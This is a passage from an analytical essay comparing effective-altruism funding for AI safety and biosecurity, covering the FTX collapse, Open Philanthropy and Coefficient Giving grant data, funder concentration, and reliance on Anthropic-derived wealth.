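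The investment arguably supported AI safety, since Anthropic does safety research and $500 million was enough to pay for a great deal of it. But the company also used its capital to build commercial products, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of FTX's money went to safety. In return, FTX received shares, which its creditors later sold at a large profit.

Counting the investment in Anthropic would also weaken the case that the two fields lost equally. AI organisations would then have lost at most about $29 million of some $530 million, or around 5%. Without Anthropic, they could have lost nearly all of their $30 million. Biosecurity lost $27 million, about 16% of the $174 million that FTX-linked sources had given or promised to pandemic work, including investments and political spending. AI therefore lost a smaller share than biosecurity if investments count and a larger share if they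 do not, though excluding investments and political spending from the biosecurity total too would narrow the second gap.

The stake in Anthropic is best left out of the balance of philanthropic funding, along with Latona's investments in drug companies. The stake still matters to the two fields more broadly, because Anthropic kept the money and went on hiring safety researchers, and its growth later gave some of its staff fortunes they could donate.

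## What the grant records show before and after the collapse

Open Philanthropy's grants did not shift suddenly from biosecurity to AI safety when FTX failed. It gave AI safety between two and three dollars for every dollar it gave biosecurity in 2022, and about two dollars in 2023 and 2024. The ratio jumped to about 11 to 1 in 2025, more than two years after the bankruptcy.

The table shows giving by Open Philanthropy, later Coefficient Giving, in millions of dollars. Some entries are counts of grants and others are trends or averages. The ratios for 2018, 2020 and 2021 therefore show the general level of giving and could be quite inaccurate for any single year.

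| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity | Ratio | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 31 | 22 | 1.4 to 1 | AI trend, biosecurity average |
| 2019 | 40 | 41 | 1 to 1 | Estimates for all effective altruism donors |
| 2020 | 50 | 22 | 2.3 to 1 | AI trend, biosecurity average |
| 2021 | 59 | 22 | 2.7 to 1 | AI trend, biosecurity average |
| 2022 | 75 | 29 | 2.6 to 1 | AI remainder, biosecurity projected from half a year |
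| 2023 | 46 | 22 | 2.1 to 1 | AI count, biosecurity average |
| 2024 | 64 | 30 | 2.1 to 1 | AI count, biosecurity recent pace |
| 2025 | 324 | 30 | 11 to 1 | AI count, biosecurity recent pace |
| 2026, to mid-October | 241 | 24 | 10 to 1 | AI count, biosecurity recent pace |

### Where the yearly figures come from

Grilo (2022) estimated the AI trend in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* by fitting a straight line to the yearly totals for 2015 to 2021. AI grants grew by about $9 million a year, in 2020 dollars. The line explains only 42% of the variation between years, because a single very large grant can double a year's total. The line's average is more reliable, because a fitted line always passes through the average of the data, which here is about $31 million a year, or $216 million over the seven years.

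*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants at $46 million in 2023 and $63.6 million in 2024. It also gives a running total of $336 million, apparently up to the end of 2023. Subtracting the $216 million and the 2023 grants leaves about $75 million for 2022. That figure is rough because it combines two people's counts, and only some of the dollars are adjusted for inflation.

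Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* showed a running total of over $200 million for the programme by 2024, an average of about $22 million a year since 2015. The 2019 estimate of $41 million is nearly twice that average. Although the estimate includes other donors, the programme's funding probably changed sharply between some years.

By 2026 the programme's total had passed $260 million. An increase of $60 million over two years implies roughly $30 million a year, but both the amount and the period are uncertain. If the organisation rounded both totals down to the nearest ten million, the true increase could be between $50 million and $70 million. The 2024 and 2026 totals could also be little more than one year apart or nearly three. The yearly pace could therefore be as low as $17 million or as high as $70 million, and the 2025 ratio could be between 5 to 1 and 19 to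 1.

Individual grants point towards the lower end of that range. One stretch of Open Philanthropy's published grant list, from 2023 into 2025, has 24 biosecurity grants worth about $32 million in total. The five largest make up almost three-quarters of that. Making one of those five a few months earlier or later could have changed biosecurity's total for a year by several million dollars.

The change in 2025 is large enough to hold despite these caveats. Coefficient Giving's published AI grants for that year nearly equal the total Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety by the end of 2023. Biosecurity would have needed about $150 million in 2025, five times its estimated pace, for the ratio between the two fields to match 2024's.

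AI's share of the organisation's funding also rose, from about 12% of the $2.8 billion that Open Philanthropy had given to all causes by about 2023 to roughly a third of the about $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. Biosecurity's share fell from about 7% to about 3%, even though its yearly funding probably rose a little.

### Other funders moved earlier

Including the Future Fund's grants changes the 2022 figures most. By June, the fund had put about $20 million into AI and $30 million into biological risk. These grants lower the year's ratio of AI to biosecurity funding from 2.6 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1, so FTX's money shifted the balance towards biosecurity while it was available.

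Both causes were awarded much less after the collapse. Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund together awarded AI about $95 million in 2022, and Open Philanthropy alone awarded it $46 million in 2023. Biosecurity awards fell from about $59 million to about $22 million. That fall is slightly steeper proportionally, but biosecurity's 2023 figure is an average, and the Future Fund never paid many of its awards.

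After FTX failed, increased giving by the Survival and Flourishing Fund cushioned AI safety but not biosecurity. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that the fund spent about $30 million on AI safety in 2023. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide from the AI safety funding platform Manifund, puts the fund's giving to all causes that year at about $33 million, so biosecurity can have received at most about $3 million. In 2022 the fund had expected to distribute only about $17 million in total, so its AI giving rose by at least $13 million.

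Jaan Tallinn's fund favoured AI over biosecurity by at least 10 to 1 two years before Open Philanthropy did. This timing counts against the idea that Open Philanthropy's leaders set the direction and other donors followed. It is weaker evidence of a wide consensus, because Tallinn influenced the fund's choices. In 2025 AI still received 86% of the fund's money and biosecurity about 7%, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

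The donors who arrived after the collapse did little for biosecurity. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, published in October 2023, lists five new donors, two focused on AI, two on longtermist work in general and one on charities that support effective altruism. None specialised in biosecurity. Four of them planned to give a combined $8.5 million to $9.7 million in 2023, some of which was not new money. That total was less than a tenth of the minimum the Future Fund had planned to give in 2022.

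The figures for other funders also have gaps. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts $19.9 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for all causes in 2024, while the fund's own chart shows $41 million. Open Philanthropy supplied $3.1 million of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2023, so some money is counted twice. This makes little difference because the Long-Term Future Fund's AI grants were only about $4 million a year.

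### The growth of technical AI safety grants

The best evidence of the recent jump comes from the organisation itself, which reports that its technical AI safety giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The table also gives $46 million for 2023, but that count includes policy and other AI work, while the 2024 figure covers only technical research.

The table appears to understate AI funding in 2024. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving said in September 2026 that it had committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025. Technical work made up about 45% of that. If technical work had the same share in 2024, total AI giving that year would have been about $100 million instead of $64 million, and the ratio to biosecurity a little over 3 to 1. AI funding would have grown about threefold in 2025 rather than fivefold.

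The growth also started from a low point. An outside count of Open Philanthropy's public grants found that technical AI safety funding had fallen since peaking in 2022. About two-thirds of the 2024 money went to tests of AI models' abilities, and funding for everything else had dropped by around 80% in two years. Part of the decline may reflect grants that were not yet public. But Open Philanthropy had lost all its technical AI safety grantmakers by the time FTX collapsed, so a real fall is plausible.

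The rise after 2024 fits Coefficient Giving's account of how its expectations about AI changed. Early in 2025 it set out to prepare for the possibility that very powerful AI would arrive soon. By March 2026 Claire Zabel was building a team to do this, and leaders were looking for ways to act more urgently across all their funds. Total giving grew by more than half in 2025, so AI spending could rise steeply without cuts elsewhere.

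### The 2025 update of the historical data

Several people have tried to track effective altruism's money across many funders. An early attempt, the 2022 spreadsheet *Historical EA funding data*, covered about $2.6 billion in public grants since 2012. Its summary combined AI and biosecurity in one longtermist category, and readers soon asked for separate figures.

In November 2025 another analyst updated the spreadsheet using grant records from Open Philanthropy, GiveWell and smaller funders. The analyst removed duplicate grants and converted all amounts to 2025 dollars. The conversion raises the totals for earlier years, so recent growth looks smaller than in unadjusted figures.

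The 2025 total was an estimate because the year was not over. The analyst judged how far into the year each funder's records were complete and scaled them up to a full year. GiveWell's records, for example, seemed complete to the end of June, so the analyst left out later grants and doubled the rest. This works if a funder gives at a steady rate. Otherwise, it can distort the total by counting a large spring grant twice or leaving out a large autumn one.

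A reader asked whether AI had taken over the longtermist category, leaving "breadcrumbs" for pandemics. The analyst did a quick check and found that AI funding had grown, while funding for the other areas was about the same as in the previous five years or so. If that is right, the extra AI money was either new or came from causes such as global health. The biosecurity programme's running total also suggests that its funding stayed level or rose slightly.

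Another reader doubted this, because several organisations that study catastrophic risks other than AI had shrunk. ALLFED, which researches how to feed people after a global disaster, had cut back heavily. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute were also smaller. The Future of Humanity Institute had closed, though not explicitly for lack of money. The reader asked where the money was going if funding was level.

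The analyst replied that the finding covered only Open Philanthropy's grants and used its categories. That resolves much of the conflict, because an organisation could lose money from Tallinn or the Long-Term Future Fund while Open Philanthropy's spending stayed level. None of the groups the reader named works mainly on biosecurity, so their decline is stronger evidence about general research on catastrophic risk than about biosecurity.

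The finding also cannot show how the collapse affected biosecurity, because it leaves out the Future Fund. A field's total funding could fall by half even if its largest remaining donor gave the same amount every year.

The update's broader conclusion, that effective altruism funding had fallen steadily since 2022, did not last. After readers pointed out unpublished grants and missing funders, the analyst added estimates for them and withdrew some of the original observations. The revised 2024 and 2025 figures are more complete than those for earlier years, so comparing them with 2022 exaggerates the growth.

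### Grants in the wrong year or category

**Multi-year grants.** A grant database usually records a grant's full value on the day it is awarded. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* lists a three-year grant of $28.7 million to FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, in September 2025. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, also received a three-year grant in 2025, worth $25.6 million. Spreading both grants evenly over three years would lower AI safety's 2025 total by about $36 million, which is more than biosecurity's estimated funding for the whole year.

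Biosecurity also receives multi-year grants. In 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $4.6 million over two years for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense and $754,525 over two years for a University of Pretoria study of ultraviolet light. Because biosecurity's budget is much smaller than AI safety's, a few grants like the commission's can make funding appear to rise sharply one year and fall the next.

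When the 2025 update came out, Open Philanthropy's database may have been missing up to half of the organization's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Many of those grants have since appeared, but not all. Coefficient Giving's public list shows 189 AI grants for 2025, but its technical team alone made more than 200.

The 2026 figure is even less complete. The list shows $240.6 million in AI grants to mid-October, but Manifund found three large awards missing from the database: $160 million for an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $10 million for a new institute. Adding them doubles the total to about $480 million. Biosecurity grants may be missing too, so we can't conclude that the 2026 ratio is 20 to 1. Biosecurity funders may have more reason to keep some grants quiet, since a description could draw attention to dangerous methods.

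Recorded totals can also fall. In the second half of September 2026, the 2025 total for Coefficient Giving's GCR Opportunities Fund, which covers global catastrophic risks, dropped from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because someone had changed the date or category of some grants. Tools that copy the records add further errors. *EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) introduced a website that combines several funders' grants. A reader noticed that the site showed no Coefficient Giving grants after September 2025, although the funder's own pages listed newer ones. Foerster fixed the problem the same day.

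Open Philanthropy classifies some of its biosecurity funding under science. Its *Science Supporting Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* describes a separate programme with 16 grants worth over $36 million. Including it raises the biosecurity total as of the 2024 page by about 18%. This still leaves out some relevant work, such as $3.55 million for influenza antivirals at the Belgian university KU Leuven, which Open Philanthropy filed under its general "Scientific Research" category.

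The same project can also change category. A University of Utah project on antivirals for henipaviruses, a group that includes the deadly Nipah virus, first received $385,000 under the science programme. Its 2024 grant of $427,900 was classed as biosecurity. A count of only the grants labelled biosecurity would mistake this renewal for new funding.

Open Philanthropy filed some other biosecurity work under AI risk. This included $37,000 for SecureBio to measure how well groups of virologists do on a test it had written for AI models, according to Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*. Open Philanthropy also filed $2.3 million for Global Shield under AI risk, though Global Shield campaigns for policies on global catastrophic risks in general.

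The GCR Opportunities Fund's $85 million for 2025 is a larger uncertainty. Manifund counts it as AI safety, but the table leaves it out. The 2025 ratio of AI safety to biosecurity funding would be nearly 14 to 1 if all of it went to AI, and about 5 to 1 if half went to biosecurity.

The worst mistake in the 2022 records came from missing labels. A reader of *Historical EA funding data* calculated from Open Philanthropy's downloadable file that the funder had given $14.4 million to biosecurity and only $1.8 million to AI so far that year. The spreadsheet's compiler explained that some grants had two labels, "Longtermism" and AI risk, and that the file kept only one. A single grant of over $13 million had lost its AI label this way. Counting it as AI funding changes the ratio of biosecurity to AI funding from 8 to 1 to about even. Grilo found the same problem, with only three grants labelled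 as AI risk in the file and 107 on the website.

That reader's biosecurity figure is also the source of the 2022 entry in the table. The spreadsheet's compiler assumed that the published grants ran to about June and that 49% of the year's money was granted by then, as in earlier years, and so divided $14.4 million by 0.49 to get $29 million.

### What the Future Fund might have given

To estimate what the collapse changed, one has to guess what the Future Fund would have done next. Suppose it had awarded $160 million a year from 2023 to 2025, the amount it had awarded by September 2022. That is a cautious figure for a fund whose staff thought they could give up to $1 billion in a year. Suppose also that AI and biosecurity together kept the 38% share they had in June 2022, or about $60 million a year. The balance in any year would then be:

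(other donors' AI money + Future Fund's AI money) ÷ (other donors' biosecurity money + Future Fund's biosecurity money)

On one path the fund keeps its early split and gives about $24 million a year to AI and $36 million to biosecurity. On the other it moves towards AI as Open Philanthropy did, dividing its $60 million each year in the proportions shown in the table. For 2025 the results are:

| | AI safety | Biosecurity | Ratio |
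|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded, without FTX | $324 million | $30 million | 11 to 1 |
| Future Fund keeps its early split | $348 million | $66 million | 5 to 1 |
| Future Fund shifts towards AI | $379 million | $35 million | 11 to 1 |

If the Future Fund had kept its early split between AI safety and biosecurity, biosecurity would have had more than twice as much money in 2025, and the ratio of AI safety to biosecurity funding would have been half as high. That ratio would still have been about twice its 2022 level, so even keeping the early split could not have stopped the shift towards AI.

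Over the three years, biosecurity would have received $108 million and AI $72 million under the early split. On the other path, biosecurity would have received $44 million and AI $136 million. Which cause lost more money therefore depends on what the fund would have come to believe about AI.

There are good reasons to expect some shift towards AI. The fund's regrantors already favoured AI by about 11 to 1 in spring 2022, and FTX's stake in Anthropic gave Bankman-Fried a financial reason to pay attention to it. But the fund's staff had also found strong biosecurity proposals and hoped for more. A path between the two seems likely, starting near the early split and moving towards AI by 2025. If so, biosecurity's losses were heaviest in 2023 and 2024, when an extra $20 million to $36 million a year would have roughly doubled its funding.

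The calculation probably overstates the effect of the Future Fund's money, because other donors would have reacted to it. If the Future Fund had paid for the best biosecurity projects, Open Philanthropy might have spent less on that cause and more on AI.

By the same logic, Open Philanthropy might have filled some of the gap after the collapse, but it had limited capacity. Nine days after the bankruptcy, NunoSempere (2022) wondered in *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* whether Open Philanthropy had enough staff to evaluate another $100 million of grants a year, or would choose to hire them.

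For SecureBio, the gap did not last. Open Philanthropy's list from 2023 to 2025 includes three grants to it totaling $8 million, far more than the $1.2 million the Future Fund had promised.

FTX had been using its customers' money, so an honest FTX would have had less to give and might not have had $160 million a year. At half that rate, biosecurity's extra money under the early split falls to $54 million over the three years. These figures exclude the lobbying, election campaigns and drug trials that other parts of Bankman-Fried's network paid for.

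### ChatGPT and the timing of the shift

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The release made rapid progress in AI obvious to the public, and over the next few years many people came to expect powerful AI sooner. Any comparison of funding before and after November 2022 therefore reflects both events. If AI safety's share rises, the cause could be the loss of a donor that had favoured biosecurity, greater concern about AI, or both.

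Yearly totals cannot separate the effects of events less than three weeks apart, and monthly totals would hardly do better, because grants take months to approve and often longer to appear in public records. Open Philanthropy also paused most longtermist grants and raised its funding bar at about the same time. The end of the acute phase of COVID-19 may have reduced interest in pandemics during the same period.

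Forecasts made before FTX collapsed and ChatGPT was released provide a better baseline. In July 2022 Grilo extrapolated the trend in Open Philanthropy's AI grants to $105 million for 2025. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected $70 million.

AI giving at first fell short of the trend. Open Philanthropy gave $46 million in 2023, compared with about $82 million on the trend line after allowing for inflation. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's published grants were about three times Grilo's forecast and more than four times the Metaculus forecast.

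The FTX collapse alone does not easily explain this pattern. Losing a donor could leave good AI projects looking for money and lead Open Philanthropy to spend more on them, but that effect should have been strongest in 2023. It also could not explain why spending was more than $200 million above the trend in 2025, since the Future Fund had given AI only a small fraction of that.

The timing of ChatGPT's release does not match the growth in funding well either, because the biggest increase came two years later. Its effect may have been delayed because staff needed time to change their minds, hire grantmakers and find projects. Later AI models, which Coefficient Giving credited for part of its 2025 increase, probably mattered more.

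Future Fund regrantors chose AI over biology months before ChatGPT's release, and NunoSempere's chart of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants shows AI ahead of biosecurity in most years before 2022. ChatGPT can't explain these earlier preferences either.

Comparing biosecurity groups with one another would be a cleaner test of what the FTX collapse caused, because ChatGPT's release should have affected donors' interest in all of them in much the same way. If groups that had relied on FTX shrank more in 2023 and 2024 than similar groups that had not, the difference would be a fair estimate of the damage. The groups would have to be similar because FTX had often backed young organisations that might have struggled anyway.

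## How far the tilt towards AI depends on its present donors

Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the known money for AI safety in 2025 and will probably provide about half in 2026. Its share of biosecurity funding is harder to measure but probably larger. If Coefficient stopped giving, biosecurity would lose a larger share of its funding than AI safety would, and AI safety would still receive most of the remaining money.

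### Who pays for AI safety

The table gives Manifund's estimates as of November 2026, in millions of dollars. The last column gives the number of full-time-equivalent staff each funder has working on AI safety.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 18 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 11 |
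| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | 100 | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Unknown | 10 | 2 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | 140 |

Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for 2026 appears to cover all catastrophic risks. It expects to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity this year, which leaves at most about $900 million for AI and lowers the total to about $1.75 billion. Even $900 million may be too high, because the AI grants Manifund had traced by mid-October came to about $527 million, counting the three large awards missing from the public database and everything from the GCR Opportunities Fund.

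Other funders' figures for 2026 are partly based on plans. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, has removed its $200 million target from its website and now says only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger" than 2025. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, also gives to animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but by November it had not published a list of them.

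Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A single funder gives an index of 1, and ten equal funders give 0.1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration.

In 2025, Coefficient's share of 0.72 contributed 0.52 to the index. Longview added 0.01 and all other funders together added less than 0.01, for a total of 0.54, which is equivalent to fewer than two equal funders. If Coefficient gives AI $900 million in 2026, the index will fall to about 0.31, equivalent to a little over three equal funders. It would be 0.33 if Coefficient gave AI the whole $1 billion and 0.21 if it gave only $527 million.

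These calculations treat each organisation as a separate source of money, but some organisations share donors. Dustin Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round. Until this year, the main round had only one funder at a time, who in recent rounds was Jaan Tallinn. Moskovitz also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, Oliver Habryka's new fund. Counting both sums as Coefficient's raises the 2026 index from 0.31 to 0.33.

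Coefficient Giving directed about $1 billion to all causes in 2025, of which more than $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. If those donors also paid for a fifth of its AI grants, Good Ventures provided about 58% of AI safety funding that year, and the index was about 0.35.

### Who pays for biosecurity

Nobody appears to keep a similar list of biosecurity funders. The table below combines what is known about grants for work on engineered pandemics and related topics. It leaves out governments and foundations that mainly support ordinary pandemic preparedness.

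| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | About $30 million | More than $100 million expected | The 2025 figure could be anywhere from $17 million to $70 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $2.6 million | Unknown | Biosecurity's share of the 2026 round |
| Hewlett Foundation | Unknown | $3.4 million | Other grants, and how many years this one covers |
| OpenAI Foundation | None known | Unknown | Biological share of its AI resilience grants |
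| BlueDot Impact | Almost none | Unknown | Split between AI and biosecurity |
| Halcyon Futures | Unknown | Unknown | Split between AI, cybersecurity and biosecurity |
| Known total | About $33 million | More than $103 million | |

The Hewlett grant pays Stephen Turner and colleagues at the University of Virginia to study how well AI models' benchmark scores reflect real laboratory abilities, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

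Among the known funders, biosecurity's Herfindahl index for 2025 is about 0.85, much higher than AI's. But the funding data are incomplete, and if many small donors gave another $30 million in total, the index would fall to 0.23.

Individual grants give a better idea of the field's dependence. Open Philanthropy's $3.43 million grant to the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a SecureBio project, was larger than everything Tallinn's fund gave to biosecurity in 2025.

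### If Coefficient stopped giving

Removing Coefficient from the 2025 figures leaves AI safety with $157 million, or 28% of its funding. Biosecurity keeps $2.6 million, or 8%.

| | AI safety | Biosecurity | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, all known funders | $566 million | $33 million | 17 to 1 |
| 2025, without Coefficient | $157 million | $2.6 million | 60 to 1 |
| 2026, all known funders | $1,690 million | $166 million | 10 to 1 |
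| 2026, without Coefficient | $790 million | $66 million | 12 to 1 |

The 2026 rows assume that a quarter of the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million goes to biosecurity. This is only a guess, based on biology being one of the foundation's four main interests within AI resilience. Without an assumption like this, the Hewlett grant would be biosecurity's only known funding outside Coefficient in 2026.

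The 60 to 1 ratio is also unreliable. Another $9 million from unlisted biosecurity donors would lower it to about 14 to 1, the same as Coefficient's own balance in 2025. But biosecurity would need about $150 million more to match AI safety's funding, so the tilt towards AI would very probably remain without Coefficient's money.

Other donors might replace much of the lost AI money. They expect to give AI about $790 million in 2026, more than the entire field received in 2025. A more cautious count includes only money they have already raised, recommended or begun to approve, uses 2025 figures for funders with nothing firmer, and excludes Moskovitz's contributions to other funds. By that count, they would still give about $390 million, roughly two and a half times what they gave in 2025.

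Other funders would find it harder to replace Coefficient's staff, who make up more than half of the 140 people in Manifund's table. The OpenAI Foundation had publicly named only three people working on AI resilience by November, though it was hiring for 15 roles across the foundation. Some of Coefficient's grantmakers would presumably take jobs with other funders. Michael Belinsky, who led AI safety grantmaking at Schmidt Sciences, moved to the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026.

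The new money might also pay for different work. Coefficient Giving argued in 2025 that money is less interchangeable in policy than in services such as health care, because people judge policy groups partly by who funds them. A group campaigning for stricter rules on OpenAI could not comfortably depend on a foundation whose wealth is in OpenAI shares. Astralis, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, but its expected giving is a tenth of Coefficient Giving's. AI safety could therefore keep most of its budget but lose many of the industry's critics.

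Biosecurity has fewer obvious replacement donors, and some of the smaller funds that used to support it have turned to AI. The Long-Term Future Fund, which funded both causes, closed in August 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, focuses on AI. Longview has public funds for work on AI and nuclear weapons but none for biosecurity.

BlueDot Impact is an exception. It offers up to $200,000 to start a new AI safety or biosecurity project, and all ten projects on its November list of ideas were in biosecurity. However, BlueDot could not replace Coefficient, which provides part of its money and funds the career grants that BlueDot took over from it in September.

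Governments could take over some biosecurity work more easily than a foundation could. The United Kingdom is putting £100 million into a laboratory for AI and biosecurity, comparable to what Coefficient plans to give to biosecurity in 2026. But a state laboratory would not fund lobbying in Washington or small groups elsewhere, and a government can lose interest after an election.

### If a few people changed their minds

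Coefficient could alter the balance much more by changing its priorities than by withdrawing, because its money would move from AI safety to biosecurity instead of leaving both. Moving half the difference between the two fields' funding would make them equal.

To even the balance between AI safety and biosecurity in 2025, Coefficient would have had to move about $267 million, or 65% of its AI money, to biosecurity. In 2026 it would have to move about $762 million, or 85% of the $900 million it might give to AI. A few people at one organisation could nearly have evened the balance in 2025, but by 2026 other funders had grown enough to make that much harder. Moving half of Coefficient's AI money in 2026 would still leave AI ahead by about two to one.

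Very few people would have to agree to reverse the tilt towards AI. Alexander Berger runs Coefficient, and its president, Emily Oehlsen, oversees its work on catastrophic risks. Cari Tuna and Moskovitz provide most of its money. If these four concluded that engineered pandemics deserved more than AI, other staff could object but probably could not stop them. Tuna and Moskovitz could also act alone, since the staff can only recommend how to use the donors' money.

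Some evidence suggests that the tilt does not depend on particular staff. By early 2026 Berger had an almost entirely new leadership team. Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who had long worked on AI strategy, all left in 2025, yet AI funding grew quickly that year. Their successors evidently also thought AI deserved more money, though Coefficient may have chosen them partly for that reason.

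Past commitments would also slow a reversal. Coefficient has promised Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years, and 43 of the 119 staff who work on its grants are on AI teams. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, which invites people to found AI safety organisations and offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million, depending on the stage. Dropping new groups soon after inviting people to found them would waste much of that effort. A sudden reversal would also break with Coefficient's practice of spreading large budget cuts over several years.

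But leaders can raise biosecurity's budget without turning against AI. Coefficient plans to give biosecurity more than $100 million in 2026, over three times the estimated amount for 2025. If AI grants reach $900 million, the ratio of AI to biosecurity funding will be at most 9 to 1, compared with about 14 to 1 in 2025. So a decision within the same small group seems to have already made the balance a little less lopsided.

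### If AI companies lost value

Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies provide a fairly small part of current funding. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is about 14% of expected AI safety giving in 2026. Some donors who give through Longview or other funds may also have AI wealth, but the tilt towards AI predates most of this money and could continue without it.

Future funding may depend much more on AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders each own about 240 million shares and have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Their pledges total about 1.34 billion shares. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 in November, and they closed at $88.91 on 20 November, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. At that price the pledges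 were worth about $119 billion.

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares into its Public Benefit Fund. The next table shows how lower share prices would affect both holdings. Its last column is based on the assumption that the founders give away 1% of the pledged shares each year.

| Share price | Founders' pledges | Public Benefit Fund | 1% of pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| $88.91 | $119 billion | $75 billion | $1.2 billion |
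| 50% lower | $60 billion | $38 billion | $600 million |
| 80% lower | $24 billion | $15 billion | $240 million |
| 95% lower | $6 billion | $3.8 billion | $60 million |

Even after an 80% fall, the founders could give about as much each year as the OpenAI Foundation is expected to give to AI safety in 2026. They could also give away their shares faster. A crash would therefore not necessarily leave AI safety short of money, particularly if grants had never grown to match the donors' peak wealth.

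The danger is greater if organisations hire people because they expect that wealth. A group that expands when shares are expensive will still have salaries to pay after the price falls. The shares could also fall as quickly as they have risen. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, gave the company's latest valuation in June as $965 billion. The closing price on 20 November implied about $1.5 trillion, judging by the size of the Public Benefit Fund's stake, though part of the increase was cash that investors had just paid in.

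None of the $119 billion is promised to AI safety or biosecurity, and the founders may prefer global health, scientific research or something else. However, they have one less reason to delay giving because, as Lichtenberg noted, the company's special voting share lets each founder keep a say over the controlling vote even after giving away 98% of their stock.

The Public Benefit Fund has a broad purpose as well. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists help for workers affected by AI as an example of what the fund might pay for, and says that safety research mostly stays inside the company. The fund starts with 5% of Anthropic's shares, and the board may add another 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the company's value rose by half and the board added the 2%, the fund's stake would be worth about 2.1 times as much (7% of 1.5, compared with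 5% of 1), so the fund could grow faster than the company.

The Herfindahl index does not measure this kind of risk. Suppose the founders gave AI safety $1.2 billion a year on top of the $1.75 billion expected in 2026. The index would fall to 0.13 if they were counted as seven separate donors, but it would be 0.27 if they were counted as one. The second figure is the better guide to the effect of a fall in Anthropic's share price.

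A crash might also change donors' beliefs. If shares fell because AI progress had slowed, people would have less reason to expect powerful systems soon, and even donors with no money in AI companies might give less. If shares fell because investors had paid too much for companies whose technology was still improving quickly, the case for AI safety would be as strong as before, and donors such as Good Ventures could help replace the lost funding.

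Coefficient and Good Ventures sometimes invest in AI and biosecurity companies, but to limit Coefficient's exposure, they donate the shares by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, a global health charity. Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Donating the shares keeps its AI policy grants independent of the companies' success, but gives up any profits that could have paid for more safety work.

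### Whether agreement among funders counts as evidence

Thirteen funders now put substantial money into AI safety, so the tilt towards AI looks less like the opinion of one rich couple. But if those funders got their views from the same few people, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had studied the question separately.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose that *n* people estimate how important AI is compared with biosecurity. Each estimate has the same variance, *v*, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. The variance of their average is then:

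*v* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*

The average of *m* fully independent estimates has variance *v* ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judgements the group is worth:

*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation | 13 funders | 26 funders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If the correlation *r* between funders' judgements is 0.5, thirteen funders are worth slightly fewer than two independent ones, and doubling their number adds almost nothing. A group of any size is worth at most 1 ÷ *r* independent judgements. Finding a few funders who reached their views in a different way would help more.

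Nobody has measured the correlation, but it is unlikely to be low. In addition to the staff links between Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, several people now advise more than one funder. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, sits on an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences with Cotra. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

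However, these funders disagree about a good deal. Tallinn wants limits on AI development, including speed limits and off-switches. Macroscopic is concerned with misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. Astralis concentrates on safety and governance in Asia and Europe. They probably did not all come to AI safety through the same argument, so a mistake in one argument would not discredit them all.

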